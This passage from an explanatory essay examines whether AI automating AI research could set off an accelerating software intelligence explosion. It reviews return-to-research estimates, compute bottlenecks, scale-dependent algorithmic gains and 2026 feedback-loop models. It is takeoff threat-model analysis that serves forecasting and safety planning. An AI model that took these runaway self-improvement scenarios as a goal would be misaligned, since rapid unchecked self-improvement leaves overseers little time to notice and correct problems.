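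The one-month starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They expect that once AI can do all the work, developers will be able to run the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers, which they think might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Their examples also ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r$ still at 3, each doubling would take 21% less time than the last instead of 37% less.

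### Estimates from the history of research

Economists began estimating $r$ for reasons unrelated to AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, applies a version of Jones's equation to the US economy and several industries. Its central estimate for the whole economy is about 0.32. For computer chips, density doubled about twenty times over roughly four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That puts $r$ near 5, close to the 5.2 that Davidson estimates for hardware from different data. Chip progress needed ever more researchers even though the return to research was well above 1. If chips could have done this research themselves, and the results could have been built instantly, progress would have accelerated.

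These values are too far apart to simply borrow an estimate from another industry. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) collected data on several kinds of software and compared ways of estimating $r$ from that data.

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort, as Davidson did for image recognition. This works if progress has already settled at the pace that growth in research can sustain. Otherwise the ratio can be badly wrong, as it was for the chess program Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues converted the recorded gains in playing strength from each version into computing time saved, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers and volunteers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an $r$ of 2.4. When they fitted Jones's equation to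 the whole series, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps, they got 0.83, which is on the other side of the threshold.

For the other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people who had published on the subject. The table also includes their own estimate for the US economy, based on the data that Bloom and colleagues used.

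| Field | Period | Measure of progress | Estimated $r$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1948–2014 | Output from a given amount of labour and capital | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if research has any positive effect |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Efficiency doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
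| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | Data needed halved every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | Efficiency doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover 90% of the probability. All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and that case has some of the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling for chips with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

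One growth rate per field isn't enough to fit an equation with several unknowns, so they started with a very broad range of guesses and used the data to narrow it. Their initial 90% range for $r$ was 0.027 to 37.5, centred on 1. The data narrowed this range considerably, but the result is only valid if Jones's equation holds in these fields, and a single growth rate per field isn't enough to test that.

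Chess is the best case because it has 255 measurements of progress, and the amount of testing rose and fell enough for its effect to show up. Even there, Erdil and colleagues call the evidence weaker than they would like. The estimate isn't significantly below 1. A switch to neural networks in 2020 also produced a sudden jump, which they deliberately included in the fitting data when they checked the model's predictions. Causation may also run the other way, if volunteers run more tests when the program seems ready to improve.

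The US economy has a much longer record, but research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974. Nobody can tell from this record whether progress depended strongly on research and quickly got harder, or depended weakly on it and got harder slowly. The 67 years of figures are worth only about three independent observations for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. There are good reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but they have to come from other evidence. The failure also lends some support to critics who think Bloom and colleagues measured research wrongly.

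### Who counts as a researcher

Measuring research effort is the hardest part of these studies. For chess software, one could count the people who work on the best chess programs, on any chess program, or on any game software. A new specialty often grows much faster than the field around it, so a narrow count tends to give a lower $r$.

Computer vision shows how large the effect can be. Davidson's original 2.5 for image recognition came from efficiency that doubled every 16 months and research that doubled in a little under four years. Erdil and colleagues had efficiency doubling every nine months. They counted only people who published on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. That group was small in 2012, and their figures imply that it doubled about every 13 months. Combining Davidson's efficiency growth with Erdil and colleagues' research growth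 gives an $r$ of about 0.8, while the reverse combination gives about 5. The two studies cover nearly the same field, and the slight difference in the years they cover can't explain much of this sixfold range.

Counting only researchers also leaves out the computing power they used for experiments. If computing power grew along with the number of researchers, some of the progress credited to people came from the computers. An estimate based on researchers alone would then be too high for a world where AI multiplies the researchers but the number of chips stays fixed.

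Software progress is hard to reduce to one number. A new algorithm may save much computation on large problems and almost none on small ones. Progress on a narrow test may also overstate progress on the broader task, which is why Davidson halved his estimate of 2.5.

The pace of the loop is even more uncertain than its direction, because it depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. For computer vision, the 90% range is 0.29 to 6.0 for $\lambda$ and 0.22 to 4.1 for $\beta$. The middle estimate of $\lambda$ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Duplicated effort would have the opposite effect, and few people would believe this of a real research field. So even if $r$ is 1.44 in computer vision, we can't work out from these data how much faster each doubling would be.

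### From human researchers to AI researchers

From evidence of this kind, Eth and Davidson estimate that $r$ for AI software is about 1 to 4. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop with fixed hardware, because the AI researchers would have to share a fixed amount of computation for their experiments. The lower range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it. They conclude that an accelerating loop is plausible, and their estimates don't support a much stronger claim.

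Eth and Davidson give more weight to language models than to the other fields, because AI systems that do research would probably be built from them. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of six months as a compromise between the two, which puts $r$ above 1 if total research effort takes more than six months to double. They judge that it probably does.

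Averaging training and running costs hides a difference that matters for the loop, because the number of AI researchers depends on running costs, while most of the data on efficiency concern training. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at about the same rate, but acknowledge that some advances affect them differently. A model that achieves the same performance at a tenth the size costs a tenth as much to run but only a hundredth as much to train, because it also needs less data. If all progress were of this kind, an $r$ of 1.4 measured from training costs would be only 0.7 in the loop. Other advances reduce only the running cost, which would make $r$ in the loop higher than the value measured from training costs. The assumption of equal rates is therefore reasonable, but an error in it could move the estimate across the threshold.

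Better software gives AI new abilities as well as reducing the compute needed for existing ones, and Eth and Davidson think the new abilities have been the more important part of recent progress. To account for this, they count an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This definition makes $L = CA$ true for every kind of improvement, but the $A$ in the loop then differs from the $A$ that researchers have measured. They admit that the unit is unclear until AI is doing the research. If new abilities add a lot, estimates based on efficiency alone are too low.

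Ord makes a related objection to the whole approach. If $A$ is efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour while each AI stays as clever as before, but Good's argument was about machines becoming more intelligent. Ord treats such a model as roughly a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent when that was a better use of their time. However, the model still doesn't describe the intelligence explosion itself.

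The human record may also be a poor guide to $\lambda$. AIs doing research might coordinate better than people do, because they could share everything they know and developers could copy one of them after it had worked out a plan. Eth and Davidson expect less duplicated effort for this reason. But a million copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas. Even a modest change in $\lambda$ matters, because $r$ is proportional to it. With $\beta$ at 0.5, raising $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.6 raises $r$ from 0.8 to 1.2.

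Despite these doubts, the possibility has already affected safety planning at Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite work on economic growth models and consider it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop. They infer that people might have very little time to notice new problems, and that AI may have to take on more of the safety work.

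### How far the loop could go

A value of $r$ above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't determine how much AI gains before something stops it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research, again with hardware fixed. They draw three inputs at random:

- Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster when AI takes over.
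- The return to research is between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs before it reaches a ceiling, and $r$ falls as it gets closer.

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. A year's worth is AI's recent annual progress from software and computation combined, so software alone has to match the contribution of both.

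The range chosen for $r$ largely determines how often the simulated loop accelerates. Davidson and Houlden spread their draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 58% of them start above 1. With a range from 0.3 to 2.7, which the historical estimates do little to rule out, only 45% would start above 1.

The forecast of three years of AI progress in one depends less on acceleration than one might expect. The middle of the range for the initial speed-up is eightfold. If software has recently accounted for half of AI progress, as the forecast assumes, a year of software progress at eight times the old speed amounts to four years of AI progress, even if the loop never gets faster. Fitting ten years into one usually requires acceleration as well, or a much larger initial jump.

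If the loop does accelerate, most of the eventual gain depends on how high the ceiling is. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve by 6 OOMs in a little over seven months. If nothing slowed it down, the next 10 OOMs would take another two weeks. Slower progress near the ceiling would spread this gain over a longer time. The record for computer vision, with ten years of doublings every nine months, covers only about 4 OOMs, so it can't show whether $r$ would stay the same over the next 6, let alone 16.

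*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its estimate of the ceiling on various people's views about how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and how large each gain might be. Others then reviewed the results. In a comment on the paper, one of its authors called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted that the real uncertainty is far larger than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

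## Limits on the loop: experiments, scale and the tasks AI cannot yet do

In the loop described so far, better software speeds up research only by supplying more research labour. But AI researchers also need to run experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips, a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for results. The loop could also stall if new algorithms help only in larger training runs, or if people still have to do part of the work. Eth and Davidson allowed for the shortage of computing power for experiments by roughly halving their estimate of the return to research, $r$. Other modellers have written such limits into the equations.

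### The substitution formula

Economists often represent a bottleneck with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research, it combines labour and experimental computation into a single amount of research effort:

$$F = \left[\gamma\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is computation for experiments, $L$ is research labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight on computation. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At $\sigma = 0$, extra labour is useless without extra computation to match. At $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

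Suppose the weights are equal, computation stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, both inner exponents are $-1$, and effort is $1/(0.5 + 0.005)$, or about 2. If $\sigma$ is 1, effort is the square root of 100, or 10. If $\sigma$ is 2, effort is $(0.5 + 5)^2$, or about 30.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling on effort | $r$ needed for acceleration at 100 times the labour |
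|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 101 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none | 1.1 |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, more labour cannot push effort past the ceiling, and the loop stops accelerating well before effort reaches it, as the last column shows. With computation fixed, 1% more labour adds less than 1% to effort, so $r$ must be high enough to compensate. At $\sigma = 1$ with equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5%, so $r$ must exceed 2, which is equivalent to halving $r$ and keeping the threshold at 1. At $\sigma = 0.7$, $r$ must exceed 8.2, but the highest central estimate that Erdil and colleagues found for any kind of software was 3.54.

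For any $\sigma$ below 1, the required $r$ keeps rising as labour grows, so the loop must eventually slow down unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that exception implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

### What the AI companies' records show

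Economists can estimate $\sigma$ from how companies respond to prices. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$% more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu applied this reasoning to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On that estimate, labour can easily replace computation and the loop faces no ceiling.

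They then replaced one input, raw computation, with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its biggest training runs, because larger models may need larger experiments. The new estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. $\sigma$ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, a company with a fixed number of such experiments would gain nothing from more researchers.

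The same records can support both answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 400 times as much per researcher, which implies a $\sigma$ of 2.6. If the company's largest training runs also grew a thousandfold, one experiment at that scale now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company runs 0.4 times as many per researcher. A hundredfold price rise has reduced use by only 60%, which implies a $\sigma$ of 0.2. By this measure, labour seems to be a poor substitute for those experiments.

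The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the version with large experiments, the assumed ratio makes the number of experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

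The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Different definitions of training may explain part of the conflict. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

Whitfill and Wu's result for raw computation is less secure than its standard error suggests. They say all their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of computation differently, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. Also, if the raw-computation version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. They don't choose between the two versions, and their data leave $\sigma$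 almost unconstrained.

### Why the limit might come late

Estimates from other industries suggest that the loop would stall early. One estimate of $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, is 0.7 for American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a value this low in AI research would stop the loop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, is the main reply to this argument. It objects that a $\sigma$ of 0.7 would let an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speed up progress only about five- or sixfold on today's chips. Forethought finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible and doubts one below 30-fold, because such researchers could choose better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every part of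 the software. It therefore thinks $\sigma$ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. That range is based on discussions with AI researchers and reasoning about what they could do with more labour, not on measurement, while the manufacturing figure is of doubtful relevance to AI research.

There are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. Studies of this kind often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes only about twofold, whereas the loop would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers might become smarter as well as more numerous. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Estimates of $\sigma$ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms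 need time to reorganise around whatever has become abundant. Automated researchers might do this in days or weeks.

Forethought concludes that a shortage of computation probably wouldn't stop the loop in its early stages. This is fairly persuasive as a claim about the speed of research. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises about tenfold at $\sigma = 0.83$ and 32-fold at $\sigma = 1$. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises about 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. But a loop can run ten times faster than today's research without accelerating. At $\sigma = 0.83$, $r$ must be above 3.5 for the loop to be accelerating when labour has grown only a hundredfold.

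Better software might loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula then double, so effort doubles whatever $\sigma$ is, and the condition is again only that $r$ exceeds 1. This doesn't happen in Whitfill and Wu's version with large experiments, because the largest training runs benefit from better algorithms too, so the number of experiments a company can run at the effective scale of those runs stays the same.

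Forethought answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. It adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of possible experiments near the largest scale has fallen. Progress should have slowed if it depended strictly on that number. This is useful evidence against a $\sigma$ near zero, though the number of researchers also grew, which may have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

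Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of a large software explosion despite limited computation. It defines such an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training computation within a year, without new hardware.

### Experiments that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how much depends on this part of the model. Their formula for $r$ gives about 0.96, based on OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power since late 2022 and estimates of how fast training became more efficient. They guess that computation accounts for two-thirds of research spending. In the Cobb–Douglas case with that weight, a loop on fixed hardware gets only a third of the benefit, which reduces $r$ from 0.96 to about 0.3. The same adjustment brings all their other estimates below 1, including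 those that had been well above it.

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from existing data, so they propose experiments. One would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. Another would develop algorithms in small training runs and test how well they work in large ones. A third would separate gains due to better algorithms from gains due to better data. They don't expect these experiments to settle the debate, partly because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing power as one of the world's largest training runs.

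Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. The answers would be guesses, but informed ones, because managers trade off researchers against computation every week.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures something close to this trade-off. The researchers gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model had up to 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. It chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every case. 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching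 scores comparable to the baseline with 2.3 times less computing time on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

In these small experiments, better judgement replaced computation. The saving has doubled about every three months among the leading models since December 2025. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing time they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. They also warn that finishing in half the time on one chip isn't the same as needing half as many chips, since a researcher learns between experiments. Their result measures the rate at which judgement replaces computation at one small scale. Estimating $\sigma$ would require knowing how that rate changes as AI labour becomes far more abundant.

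METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found inexpensive improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' budget covered both their own running costs and the chips for experiments, so the test doesn't show which of the two limited their progress. METR (2026) also cautions that problems in such benchmarks often differ from research on the most advanced models. An agent may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised.

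### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Even with unlimited experiments, better algorithms might not help much without larger training runs. The usual models multiply software efficiency by training compute, so a tenfold improvement in software has the same effect at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with older and newer algorithms.

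Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Eth and Davidson's eight-month halving time comes from the same work. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the main innovations of the period. Most of these innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the ones they tested gave a gain of 7.9 times, well short of the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times.

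Much of the missing progress appeared when they changed the scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, an early Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to 352 times. Developers had also learned to divide computation better between model size and training data, which added another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

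Including the smaller innovations, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it came from the two changes whose value grows with scale. They think algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold over the period for very small training runs, less than hardware improved in a decade.

If the gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to grow by 63% a year as computation increases, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress. If we estimated $r$ from the first comparison, we would credit researchers with gains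 that came from buying more chips.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had left gains that grow with scale out of its main model because they looked negligible in its statistical fits. Those fits used published models, whose developers were adopting new algorithms and using more computation at the same time. Controlled experiments can better separate the two effects. But Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on an enormous extrapolation. The researchers also didn't test improvements in data, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a limit of this kind suggestive but the evidence shaky.

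The consequences for the loop could be severe. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate them with a deliberately extreme equation, where $A$ is software and $T$ is training computation:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose $T$ is 1,000 and $A$ is 100, so capability is 100,000. Making software ten times better raises capability to a million. A second tenfold improvement adds nothing, because $A$ is then larger than $T$. Capability stays at $T^2$ until developers do larger training runs, whatever the values of $r$ and $\sigma$.

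This limit would be easy to miss in historical data. If algorithms were already ahead of the available computation, capability would have grown as $T^2$. Someone who measured software in the usual way, by dividing capability by $T$, would get $T$ and mistake the growth of computation for progress in software.

Cunningham and colleagues also argue that the past may be misleading because developers expected computation to keep growing, and so looked for algorithms that worked well at large scale. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more computation than they would have, and no way to test them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have a strong reason to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of response to incentives directed technical change. On this explanation,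 gains at small scale were modest because developers were not looking for them, and larger gains may have been possible.

We can't test this explanation against the history of the largest models, because their developers never had to work for long with a fixed amount of computation. But that history casts doubt on how much AI could learn from small experiments. The Transformer's advantage looks modest in small runs. Developers also followed a poor rule for dividing computation between model size and data, partly because earlier researchers had derived it from models that were too small. An AI confined to small experiments could discard a good idea or make a similar mistake.

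### The work left to people

Davidson's ceiling on how much automation can add while people still do some of the tasks also comes from the substitution formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same ceiling to AI research. The ceiling's exponent is $1/(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ here measures how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. Davidson guessed that the exponent was 3, while Tadepalli uses a $\sigma$ of 0.61, which makes it about 2.6. With that exponent, automating half the tasks can increase research effort at most sixfold, and automating 90% can increase it at most about 370-fold.

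AI never automates every task in this model, but progress can still accelerate if AI's range of tasks and its efficiency, meaning how much work it does on the same chips, both improve fast enough. The range has to grow because human work on the remaining tasks holds back the rest, and efficiency has to grow because each new task otherwise takes computation away from the others. Tadepalli calculates a return to research for each, and both must exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for the range of tasks, which he infers from the growth of METR's time horizon, and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency.

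When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random, progress accelerates in 49% of cases. The rate of efficiency progress affects this result most. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest rates, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli also leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, and so the other limits in this section. Including them could lower the 49% considerably.

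AI may also be better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, making one of them 100 times more efficient reduces the total computation by only about half, the same twofold gain as in the example with $\sigma = 0.5$. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected part accounts for most of the computation. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the change from the LSTM architecture to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale.

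## Measuring the strength of the loop: the elasticity models of 2026

Forecasters who want to include all these limits must choose an equation for each, with little evidence to guide them. Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid most of those choices. They reason that whether AI progress is currently speeding itself up depends only on how strongly each part of the loop responds today to the part before it. Forecasters could measure those responses without knowing how research would go with a million AI researchers.

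They are looking for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds people or chips. This can begin before AI does all the research.

### Multiplying along each loop

The method starts with a diagram of causes, in which each arrow has an elasticity. In the basic version, software affects its own improvement by two routes. Past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find, and better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. Multiplying the elasticities along each route, then adding the routes together, shows how much 1% better software raises the amount of improvement made each month. Progress accelerates if

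$$(1-\beta) + a\,c > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect in Jones's equation. In the second, $c$ is the percentage gain in capability from 1% better software, and $a$ is the percentage gain in monthly improvement from 1% more capable AI. The threshold is 1 because when software is 1% better, its monthly improvement must also be 1% larger to keep the growth rate the same.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.4. The direct route contributes 0.6, so growth would slow down without AI's help. If 1% better software makes AI 1% more capable, and that speeds up research by 0.6%, the second route adds 0.6. The total is 1.2, so growth accelerates. Jones's equation gives the same 1.2 when AI supplies all the researchers and $\lambda$ is 0.6, but the new condition also applies when AI does only part of the research.

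A result above 1 applies only to the moment of measurement, since any of the elasticities can change later. Ord's point that the same data can fit equations that imply very different futures applies here too.

### Adding chips and the economy

This sum is enough when software is the only thing that builds up over time. If better AI also leads to better chips, and better chips to better AI, the condition has to cover both. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive it for any number of research fields that help one another. Suppose, for illustration, that software and chips have these effects:

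| A 1% improvement in | raises monthly progress in software by | and monthly progress in chips by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Chips | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Neither field would accelerate by itself, because 0.7 and 0.8 are both below 1. But if both improve by 1%, monthly progress rises by 1.1% in each, so growth accelerates in both. This 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the effects multiply a set of improvements when the proportions between them stay the same. Growth accelerates if it is above 1, however many fields the table has.

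The podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, with the economist Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the model, lists three loops in the model, through software, hardware and general technological progress. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years. They find that tasks AI can't do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

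Cunningham and colleagues also use the eigenvalue test to separate the cost of training AI from the cost of running it. Better AI can find ways to run more cheaply, which allows more AI research on the same chips and so improves training. This extra loop could push the total above 1 even if the training loop alone falls short. METR's NanoGPT test, where the agents soon ran out of improvements, suggests that it is currently weak.

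### Accelerating in some abilities but not others

To keep the loop going, AI has to get better at AI research, but not at other work such as running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise economic output. If the narrow abilities form a loop with a strength of 1.2, software progress accelerates whether or not the broad ones improve.

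Progress in broad abilities also accelerates if each 1% gain in software keeps improving them by the same percentage. But if that percentage shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% gain in software, the condition for broad abilities has an extra term of −0.3. The total falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so progress in broad abilities slows while progress in software speeds up. This could happen if broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

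Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because software, games and mathematics give quick feedback on whether an answer works, and computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They accept, though, that narrow progress could spread. An AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

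An acceleration can also end because the thing AI is improving has little room left for improvement. If the programs that run a model's calculations already use half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double their efficiency. A company that measured the strength of the loop while AI was rapidly improving these programs might get a figure well above 1 a few months before the growth stopped.

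### The calculation for 2026

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimated an ability for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks, so that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its ability. The method can compare models that never took the same test. The index's unit is arbitrary, but it cancels out of the calculation.

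For the calculation, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and $k$ is the number of ECI points gained when software becomes $e$ (about 2.7) times better.

They set $r$ to 1, because software efficiency, staff and computing power all seem to have roughly tripled each year. For $k$ they use 6.5, the slope of models' ECI scores against training computation, on the assumption that better software has the same effect as more computation. The loop therefore accelerates if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Put another way, doubling software adds about 4.5 points, and those points must at least double research effort. (The 15% is a continuous rate, which compounds to nearly 17% over a whole point.)

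They then estimate what each point has actually added. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, published with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is one doubling every 8 points, or about 9% per point. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

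### Where the verdict changes

The assumption that software improves threefold a year covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. ECI scores also reflect everything developers do afterwards. The table of evidence that Cunningham and colleagues provide includes two estimates for the whole process, one of 3.5 times a year and one of 10 times. They don't repeat their calculation with these figures, but it is easy to do while keeping their other inputs, including research effort that triples each year:

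| Software improvement per year | What it covers | $r$ | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, as in the original calculation | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | Whole process, lower estimate | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
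| 10 times | Whole process, higher estimate | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

In the last row, the threshold falls below the 9% that AI appears to have added per point, so the conclusion reverses. The reversal occurs when software improves about sevenfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

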